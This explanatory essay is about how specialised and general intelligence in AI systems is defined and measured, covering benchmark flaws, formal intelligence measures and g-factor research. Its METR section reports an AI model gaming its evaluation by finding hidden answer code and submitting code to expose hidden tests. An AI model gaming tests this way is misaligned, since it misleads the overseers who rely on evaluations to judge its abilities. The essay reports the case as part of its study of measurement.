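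### Tests that depart from the goal

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in an open-source project. The model gets the report or request and the existing code, then writes a change. It succeeds only if the changed code passes a set of hidden tests. Some tests check that the change fixes the bug or adds the feature, and others check that the rest of the code still works. The benchmark uses passing these tests as a proxy for the goal of resolving the report or request.

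A system's benchmark score can differ from its actual ability, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that nobody had asked for. One description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

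The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Most of the gap between the best model and a perfect score may therefore have come from the tests.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken overall.

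If 30% of the tasks had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored much above 70%, so the models must have passed some of the broken ones. One likely reason is that some tests were too lenient and let incomplete fixes through, which the engineers considered the main flaw in 9.4% of the tasks. We can't correct the overall score by adding or subtracting a few points, because overly strict tests make a model look worse and lenient tests make it look better.

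### Tests that the model has already seen

The problems in SWE-bench Verified and their solutions were on the public internet before most current models existed, and developers train models on text and code from the internet. To find out what three models remembered, OpenAI had GPT-5 question them about each problem over up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks and then reviewed its published examples by hand.

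Prior exposure can also help a model pass bad tests, so on problems with such tests the benchmark partly rewards memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A model that had never seen the project's release notes could have written a good solution and still failed.

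A contaminated score correctly measures how well a model does on those 500 problems, but they have already been solved, so the score is useful only if it predicts how well the model will do on new ones. Bean and colleagues report a similar problem with GSM8K, a widely used set of primary-school maths questions. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because the originals were in their training data. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private so that researchers can check for this.

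### METR and the cheating model

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a different problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's main scale is the *50% time horizon*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* stresses that this length is the time a human would need, not the time the model runs for. The scale therefore measures how difficult a task is, but not the model's speed or cost.

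Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. On one task, it found hidden source code containing the expected answer. On others, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol cheated.

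| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how often Sol does what it is asked, since a client who orders a working program doesn't want a stolen answer. But specialised intelligence is an ability, and someone who cheats in an exam may or may not have been able to pass it honestly. Like the woman with the IQ form, Sol was doing something other than what the examiner wanted. Counting every attempt in which it cheated as a failure may therefore underestimate its ability, while counting them all as successes almost certainly overestimates it.

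Leaving the attempts out seems like a fair compromise, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval for that estimate is very wide. Repeating the tests might not help if Sol kept cheating on the same tasks. Rewording the instructions might, since METR believes that prompt wording affects how much models cheat.

METR judged Sol mainly on other evidence. It concluded from the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

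### From the test to the real task

A model that passes a fair, unseen test without cheating may still perform differently in real use, as the robot did in its second warehouse. *On the Measure of Intelligence* reports that winning models on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, are often so specialised for the competition's data that nobody can use them on the real version of the problem. The paper accepts task performance as the right measure only if doing the task exactly as specified is all we want from the system.

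Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Many others used exam questions or invented scenarios, which can differ from real work in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the American maths competition AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

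In psychology, *construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. To judge it, Bean and colleagues separate a benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task it uses and the rule for scoring it. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is solving short word problems, and the scoring rule is whether the model's final answer exactly matches the correct one. Nearly every article in the review had a weakness in at least one area. About 78% defined the phenomenon, but almost half of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

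These percentages are approximate because reviewers had to make judgements about each article, and two reviewers who independently coded the same 46 articles agreed only moderately. The review covered only articles from leading academic conferences, so it may have missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

One way to check validity is to compare benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should rise and fall together. Those scores should be less closely related to scores on tests of something else. This comparison would expose a maths benchmark that mostly tests reading, but not necessarily contamination, because a model that had seen one popular maths benchmark in training might well have seen the others.

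Validity is easier to establish when the claim is modest. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of primary-school maths but want more clarity when people use it to measure logical reasoning. The robot's 940 successes are excellent evidence about picking in the first warehouse, weaker evidence about picking in general, and almost no evidence about intelligence in Legg and Hutter's wider sense. Specialised intelligence is easier to measure than general intelligence largely because the observer can test the agent on the job and in the place that the claim is about.

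## How is general intelligence defined and measured in the same terms?

Measuring general intelligence means combining an agent's results across many goals and environments into one judgement. Researchers have proposed at least three ways of doing this. The first adds up how well the agent does across all the environments, which rewards *breadth of success*. The second measures *efficiency of learning*, which is how little knowledge and practice the agent needs to become good at something new. The third measures *evenness of competence*, which is whether the agent copes with all tasks of similar difficulty or only some. The same agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

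### Breadth of success

Legg and Hutter start from *V*, the reward that an agent can expect in one environment. They multiply *V* by a weight for that environment, then add up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's "universal intelligence", a number between 0 and 1.
- Σ means that we add up the terms for every environment μ in the set.
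- *K*(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit in the shortest description halves it.

*K* depends on how much pattern something has, not on its size. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K*, because a very short program can print it. A long string of random digits has a high *K*, because usually no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

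Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because they think intelligent agents should follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an IQ test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but then gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do better on average if simple environments carry more weight.

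Suppose there are only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist gets full reward in the first and none in the other two, while a generalist gets half the reward in all three.

| | Environment A | Environment B | Environment C | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | |
| Specialist's reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist's reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.44 |

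The specialist scores higher, even though it fails completely in two of the three environments. If the environment it succeeds in had a weight of 1/8 instead, its total would fall to 0.125. The generalist would then score higher, because it does equally well in every environment and would still get about 0.44.

The formula therefore penalises specialists only because the environments they are good at usually carry little of the total weight. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue could only play chess, which has a fairly long description, so its weight is small. They argue that Deep Blue would score below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one. They aren't sure that people would score very highly either, since much of the human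 brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest description of an environment, we would have to know what every shorter program produces. Some of those programs run forever, and there is no general way to tell which ones.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimate something similar by sampling. They generate random programs in a language with eight basic symbols and use each program as an environment. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so a plain average of the agent's rewards gives more weight to simple environments. To exclude programs that never stop, they discard any that takes more than 1,000 steps in a single cycle. They also reverse each program's rewards with probability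 one half, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

The choice of programming language is a harder problem. *K* is the length of the shortest program in a particular language, and a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Legg and Veness point out that a language like Lisp, which is built around lists, would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists. A language like Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. In the three-environment example, a language that needed two more bits to describe environment A would cut its weight from 1/2 to 1/8, enough to give the specialist the lower score.

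A theorem limits this effect. Changing the language changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever we are describing, because a program can translate one language into the other. But a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter accept that a new language can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple languages.

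Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of language for describing environments can affect an agent's score as much as we like. They describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows one particular policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. If the language gives this environment an extremely short description, the environment carries most of the weight in the score. Almost any policy can then come close to the maximum score, including one that answers "yes" to every question. Changing the language can also bring AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score in the original language, close to the minimum. The paper concludes that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective".

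Leike and Hutter chose these languages to cause problems, and Legg and Veness expected an ordinary language to give useful results with ordinary learning programs. But nobody has found a principled way to pick the right language, so a score means little unless we know which one the tester used. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes this explicit by defining an agent's intelligence relative to a chosen set of weights. The formula still leaves open how to count goals and environments, because the choice of language determines how much each one counts.

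A tester who mainly cares about our world can choose the weights accordingly. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests measuring an environment's complexity relative to what we already know about the world, so that familiar situations count as simple. Without such knowledge, even an ideal agent might be useless in practice. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would start out knowing nothing about roads. Google's self-driving system would be a much better driver, though worse at tasks unrelated to driving.

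Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, raise the more basic objection that a definition based on achieving given goals leaves out how an agent comes to have goals at all. They argue that general intelligence begins with finding or forming a problem. For example, someone who starts a company has to decide what to make before anyone can judge how well she makes it. The objection applies to Malone's definitions too. We can partly meet it by treating the choice of a good problem as a goal, as an investor does when judging founders by their profits. This doesn't help with an agent whose goals are still unsettled, but Weinbaum and Veitas admit that their alternative can never be stated clearly, and they offer no way to measure it.

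### Efficiency of learning

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by the skills themselves. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither has seen before, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

For each task, Chollet's formula is roughly

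skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

To define these terms, he uses the shortest program that does the task well enough, which we can call the solution.

- Prior knowledge is the fraction of the solution that the system already contains before any training.
- Experience is the amount of relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training, as a fraction of the solution.
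- Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the solution that is still missing if we combine the untrained system with the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. It is zero if that program would also do well enough in the test.

The full definition also weights each task by how much we value it, then averages over a chosen range of tasks and over the different courses training could take.

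Suppose three robots each reach a success rate of 90% in a new warehouse. One learns from a few practice picks. Engineers have programmed another with details of nearly everything in stock, and the last has practised on millions of picks from the same shelves. With some invented figures, the formula gives these results:

| | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Prior knowledge | Experience | Result |
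|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from a few picks | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.35 |
| Knows the stock in advance | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Practises on millions of picks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A test of specialised intelligence would rate the three robots equally, but the first would probably cope best in a third warehouse.

To show how developers can "buy" skill without intelligence, Chollet describes a program that stores examples of situations with the right response to each. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar stored example and gives the same response. If its developers can generate unlimited examples, as they can for a video game, the program can eventually play as well as they like. But adding data never improves its ability to deal with anything unfamiliar.

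His real example is OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found, within days, ways to beat it reliably. It played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet accepts that skill is good evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using abilities that would also help her learn other things. A chess program may lack these abilities, because its programmers could have done the learning for it. He thinks that if we call such a program intelligent because it plays well, we are confusing the programmers' intelligence with the program's.

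Testing a system on more tasks doesn't solve this if the developers know the tasks in advance. IQ tests cover several kinds of problem, but in the 1960s a researcher named Evans wrote a program, ANALOGY, that solved one of those kinds, geometric analogies. Chollet says that in such cases the programmer, not the program, has solved the test. Legg and Hutter also worry that a collection of separate programs for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies might get a respectable score on an IQ test and be almost useless for anything else.

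Chollet therefore recommends testing a system on tasks that are new to both it and its developers. The tester should state what prior knowledge the tasks assume, and the tasks should not require facts learned at school or symbols like arrows. His own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), uses puzzles on coloured grids. It assumes only the kinds of knowledge about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry that some psychologists believe people are born with. ARC only approximates his formula. Like Legg and Hutter's, the formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

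He also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about how wide the range of tasks should be. They include every computable environment, whereas he thinks "general" makes sense only relative to a chosen range. People are general by human standards but specialists relative to everything an agent could conceivably do. For example, they are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

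The best reply to Chollet is that we normally judge intelligence by what someone can do, regardless of the resources they use. Legg and Hutter imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. We wouldn't call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. Legg and Hutter consider efficiency an important aim for engineers but no part of what intelligence is, so they would also call a system intelligent if it succeeded by looking everything up in a gigantic table.

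Their example concerns the efficient use of brainpower, while Chollet's formula measures the efficient use of information, so it doesn't refute him directly. But they also point out that their measure already rewards fast learning, because an agent that is slow to discover what earns rewards will miss many of them. Developers also couldn't easily prepare an agent in advance to succeed across a vast range of environments that they hadn't seen. If the range is wide enough, an agent of realistic size will have to learn in order to succeed, so a separate measure of learning may add little.

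Chollet's formula can also give odd results. If we start measuring a surgeon today, she already knows how to operate, so her prior knowledge is very high and her score for surgery is close to zero. Chollet would say she used her intelligence earlier, when she trained. That is consistent, but it means we can't use his measure to choose a surgeon.

*People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* studies how ordinary people make such judgements. Participants saw a single example of each agent's behaviour, so they had to use the agent's algorithm to estimate how well it would do on other inputs. If their judgements do depend on the algorithm, as the title claims, then everyday ideas of intelligence include more than achievement. This is evidence about how people use the concept, but it doesn't settle which definition is more useful.

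The choice of measure should depend on what we want to predict. If a robot will work in one warehouse for ten years, its owner needs to know its success rate there. If she will keep giving it new jobs, she needs to know how fast it learns. She would learn very little about that from its success rate on a test that its makers had seen in advance.

### Evenness of competence

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) separates an agent's *capability*, how much it can do, from its *generality*, how evenly it does it. Under this definition, an agent is completely general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low. An assistant that could do any very simple task, and nothing harder, would have low capability and high generality.

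To calculate both, they plot the agent's success rate at each level of difficulty. Capability, Ψ (psi), is the area under this curve. They then calculate a quantity called *spread*:

*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²)

Here *M* is the area under a second curve, which shows difficulty multiplied by success rate. Generality is 1/*S*, where *S* is the spread, so an agent with less spread is more general. Generality is also converted to a scale from −1 to +1 so that tests with different scales can be compared.

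Suppose three pupils sit an exam with questions of every difficulty from 0 to 10. Ann correctly answers everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. Ben has revised only half the subjects, so he correctly answers half the questions at every level. Cora gets everything below 5 wrong and everything above it right. Each has a capability of 5, but Ann's spread is 0, Ben's is 5 and Cora's is about 7.1. On the scale from −1 to +1, Ann's generality is +1, Ben's is 0 and Cora's is −1.

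Few pupils are like Cora, but machines sometimes are. Watson could win at *Jeopardy!* but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. A general agent's behaviour is also easier to predict. If Ann can answer one question, she can answer any easier question, but we would need to know Ben's subjects to predict which questions he can answer.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to a wide range of tests. In this selection of their results, a positive correlation means that more capable agents also tended to be more general.

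| Test | Who or what took it | Average generality (−1 to +1) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people and 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising distorted images | People, macaques and neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering smells | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Atari video games | 23 AI systems and a human reference | 0.83 or 0.88 | −0.17 or −0.01 |
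| Classifying iris flowers | 419 programs | 0.75 or 0.84 | −0.32 or 0.11 |

Two figures in a cell come from two ways of measuring difficulty.

The letter series show why it helps to separate capability from generality. Each item was a sequence of letters with one missing, as in an IQ test. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability scores but were less general than most of the people. The programs solved some difficult series that had the patterns they looked for, but failed easier ones with different patterns.

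In the image test, participants saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects it had shown. People were the most capable and the most general. People and macaques always succeeded more than 60% of the time on the easiest images, and none of the six neural networks did. The correlation of 0.92 may be partly due to the test's narrow range of difficulty.

The rats had to tell a new smell from ones they had met before, with up to 72 smells in a session. Most of the rats did about equally well regardless of the number of smells, so their generality was low. We would expect a rat with a fixed memory capacity to do very well up to some number of smells and then fail.

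Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. Exceptions included a set of simple learning tasks on which machines were about as capable as people and more general. They also found little sign that agents become less general as they become more capable. Psychologists have long debated a similar claim about the g factor, the single statistical factor that summarises the correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. Unlike the g factor, which describes a population, the generality metric can score a single agent.

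The orangutans' average of 0.74 and the rats' 0.28 can't be used to rank the species, because they come from different tasks and different kinds of difficulty measure. For the rats, difficulty was the number of smells. For the orangutans, it came from the group's own results, which probably raises generality, because a task then counts as easy if most of the group did well on it. Changing only the difficulty measure also changed the results for the iris classifiers. One measure gave a negative correlation between generality and capability, and another gave a slightly positive one.

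The iris programs score higher for generality than the people who did the mazes, because they classify nearly all the easy flowers correctly. Yet each program only uses four measurements to classify a flower as one of three species, which makes it an extreme specialist by any ordinary standard. The metric shows whether an agent has gaps within a set of tasks, but someone still has to choose a set wide enough for the score to reflect general intelligence.

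### How the measures compare with specialised intelligence

Malone's one-sentence definition of general intelligence is closest to breadth of success, while his fuller explanation emphasises learning and is closer to Chollet's view. Neither requires an agent to be equally good at everything, so an agent with a wide range of abilities and some surprising gaps could still count as generally intelligent.

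| | Specialised intelligence | Breadth of success | Efficiency of learning | Evenness of competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Specific goals that the observer fixes in advance | Goals in every computable environment, with more weight on simple ones | Goals within a chosen range, weighted by how much we value them | Every task in a chosen set, up to some level of difficulty |
| Novelty | Not necessary | The agent doesn't know at the start which environment it is in | Essential, for both the agent and its developers | Not necessary |
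| Learning | Matters only if the agent needs it to reach the goal | Counts as far as it increases reward | The thing we are measuring | Doesn't count, unless the tasks themselves involve learning |
| Test method | Repeat trials in one environment and compare with a baseline | Sample many random environments and average the rewards | Set new tasks, and take account of prior knowledge and practice | Plot success against difficulty and calculate the spread |

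## Is general intelligence more than a collection of specialised abilities?

We can average an agent's results on many tasks even if the tasks have nothing in common. An average of someone's marks in chess, French and swimming doesn't imply that one ability underlies all three. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether people have a single general ability, and researchers now apply the statistical methods from that debate to AI models.

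### How Spearman arrived at g

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published "General Intelligence, Objectively Determined and Measured". In one of his studies, he collected three rankings of 24 village schoolchildren by intelligence and gave them three sensory tests, such as telling apart notes of slightly different pitch. The rankings and the sensory tests had an average correlation of 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

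Spearman reasoned that inaccurate measures make a correlation look weaker than it is. The rankings correlated with each other at only 0.55, and the sensory tests at only 0.25. He corrected for this by dividing:

0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 1.02

A true correlation can't exceed 1, so Spearman concluded that intelligence and sensory discrimination had one thing in common, which accounted for the whole relationship. Twenty-four children are far too few to establish this. His correction for measurement error also treats the three sensory tests as flawed measures of a single ability, which is close to what he wanted to prove.

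His results from a preparatory school are more persuasive. They cover marks in four subjects, pitch discrimination and musical talent.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, and they mostly get smaller towards the bottom and the right. Spearman explained this by supposing that each score depends on a general factor, *g*, and a specific factor, *s*, that matters only for that test:

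score on test *i* = λᵢ × *g* + *s*ᵢ

Here λ (lambda) is the test's *loading*, or how strongly it depends on *g*. If the *s* factors are unrelated to *g* and to one another, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for maths, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music reproduce all fifteen correlations to within about 0.06. For example, the product for English and music is 0.52, and the actual correlation is 0.51.

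Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that *g* accounts for. This share is 92% for classics and 42% for music, and averages about 63% across the six. *g* usually accounts for less of the variation in wider sets of tests. Ilić and Gignac (2023) report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that people's scores on different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and that *g* accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. Researchers have also found a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer.

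Spearman's two kinds of factor turned out to be too few. L. L. Thurstone gave people 56 tests and identified seven "primary mental abilities", such as word fluency and spatial ability. Other researchers then found that people who did well in one of these often did well in the others. A widely used modern model has *g* at the top and about sixteen broad abilities below it, including short-term memory and the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

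*g* describes differences between people. If everyone had the same amount of some all-purpose ability, it would produce no differences in scores and factor analysis couldn't detect it. Conversely, finding a general factor in a population doesn't mean that each person's mind contains a single general ability.

### Correlations without a general ability

In "A Hierarchy Without a General Factor" (1916), Godfrey Thomson argued that Spearman's correlations were equally consistent with a general factor and with its absence. He later developed a theory in which the mind has many small abilities, each test draws on a sample of them, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

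Suppose there are 1,000 small, unrelated abilities. A vocabulary test uses 640 of them, chosen at random, and a puzzle test uses 490. Each test's score is the sum of a person's levels in the abilities it uses. The tests will share about 314 abilities, so their expected correlation is 314/√(640 × 490), or 0.56. Spearman's formula gives the same correlation for loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, the square roots of 0.64 and 0.49. A statistician who saw only the scores would find a general factor, even though none of the 1,000 abilities is general.

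The theory needs a lot of overlap between tests. By the same formula, classics would have to draw on 92% of all the small abilities. Nobody has identified these abilities, so we can't check how many any two tests share.

Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) proposed a different explanation, called *mutualism*, in which abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary understands more of her maths lessons, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. With only two abilities, the model settles at

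*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *M* × *x*₂

*x*₂ = *K*₂ + *M* × *x*₁

*K* is the level that each ability would reach without help from the other, and *M* is how much each gains from the other. Even if *K*₁ and *K*₂ are uncorrelated, the final abilities will correlate at 2*M*/(1 + *M*²), provided that both *K*s vary equally between people. An *M* of 0.3 gives a correlation of 0.55. *g* would then result from development rather than cause it.

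The evidence on mutualism is mixed. Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested 785 adolescents and young adults twice and found that those with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. But if abilities strengthen each other over the years, we might expect *g* to account for more of the variance in test scores as children grow up. Gignac (2014) found that the strength of *g* hardly changed with age.

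Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway (2016) proposed *process overlap theory*, which resembles Thomson's but gives a special role to executive processes, such as keeping attention on the goal. Most tests require these as well as specific skills, such as knowing words. Many tests use the same executive processes, and a weakness in them limits performance however good the specific skills are. If someone has a 50% chance of keeping track of a problem and a 90% chance of understanding its words, her chance of solving it is 45%. Perfect understanding would raise this only to 50%. The theory can therefore explain why test scores correlate more strongly among people with low scores, since weak executive processes are more likely to limit their performance.

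Since all these theories predict positive correlations, we can't tell from the correlations alone which is right. In the last three, general intelligence is a collection of narrower abilities that share parts or help each other grow. This makes it quite unlike the separate programs for chess, warehouse work and quizzes that Malone declined to count as one versatile computer.

### Gardner's separate intelligences

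Howard Gardner went much further in *Frames of Mind* (1983). He now recognises eight intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal, intrapersonal and naturalist. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain, he rejects the older view of the mind as a set of flexible, all-purpose mechanisms and thinks people are predisposed to perform particular intellectual operations. His evidence includes brain injuries that destroy one ability and leave others intact.

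The main objection is that people who do well on tests of one of these intelligences tend to do well on tests of others. Visser, Ashton and Vernon (2006) gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. The tests that mainly involved thinking, such as the linguistic, logical and spatial ones, loaded substantially on one general factor. The bodily and musical tests loaded on it much more weakly. Gardner replied that many such tests measure language and logic, even when they are meant to measure something else. That is a fair worry, but he still has little positive evidence that the intelligences are independent.

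Brain injuries that impair one ability and spare another don't settle whether general intelligence is more than a collection of specialised abilities, because two abilities can depend on different parts of the brain and still correlate across healthy people. Similarly, a broken left leg leaves the right leg intact, yet people with strong left legs usually have strong right ones. Gardner is probably right that the mind has distinct parts and that some abilities have little to do with *g*, but wrong to treat linguistic, logical and spatial ability as unrelated.

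### Chess skill and transfer

General ability does not seem to matter greatly for every specialised skill, so the best chess players may not be exceptionally intelligent by other measures. Burgoyne and colleagues (2016) combined 19 studies with about 1,800 participants and found that chess skill had an average correlation of 0.24 with cognitive ability, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in skill.

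The correlation between chess skill and reasoning about unfamiliar problems was 0.32 among young players but 0.11 among adults, and 0.32 among unranked players but 0.14 among ranked ones. General ability may matter most while someone is learning the game, with practice mattering more later. It may also be that people who reason badly tend to give up chess early, which would leave players who differ less in reasoning ability. That would lower the correlation even if reasoning still helped each of them.

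The abilities that strong chess players gain from practice are largely specific to chess. Chase and Simon (1973) briefly showed people a chessboard and asked them to reconstruct it. A master did far better than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but lost this advantage when the pieces were placed randomly. He did better because he recognised familiar patterns, not because he had a better memory in general.

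This suggests that learning chess won't make people much better at other things. *Far transfer* is psychologists' term for improvement in a skill very different from the one practised. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet (2016) combined studies of chess lessons in schools and found a gain of about a third of a standard deviation in academic and cognitive skills. But very few of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity, so the children taught chess may have improved because they were excited about doing something new. Sala, Gobet and colleagues (2019) reviewed meta-analyses of several kinds of training, including chess, music and working memory, and found that the average far transfer was zero after they allowed for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results.

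Abilities can correlate even though training one doesn't improve the others. The correlations compare different people, while training studies test whether improving one ability improves the rest. Taller people have longer arms, for example, but stretching your arms won't make you taller. The lack of far transfer counts against any version of mutualism in which a few months of practice at one skill noticeably improve unrelated ones. It is weaker evidence against slow effects over a whole childhood, or effects between closely related abilities like vocabulary and reasoning.

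### A general factor in AI models

Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in language models. They took benchmark results for 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face in March 2024 and removed models that were too similar to others, which left 591. The 12 benchmarks covered subjects such as mathematics, law, health and reading. Scores on every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

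Both figures are higher than in people. Ilić and Gignac suggest that this is partly because the tests were very reliable, since many had hundreds or thousands of questions and AI models don't get tired. The tests were also less varied than a full set of human ones, with nothing on spatial ability. A statistical model with only one factor fitted the data badly, so they had to add a second factor for knowledge and reading and allow for extra similarities between three pairs of tests. They called the main factor "artificial general ability" because the results couldn't show whether the AI models were intelligent or had merely learned a lot.

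Other early studies divided the results differently. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, roughly comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next piece of text. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) analysed 77 models from 21 families. The first component in its analysis was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

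More recent studies still find a dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on creativity in six domains and found a single factor that accounted for 81.5%. It calls this the "c-factor", which is unrelated to the c factor for groups. The share was still 76.8% in a check designed to control for general capability, so creativity in these models may be distinct from it.

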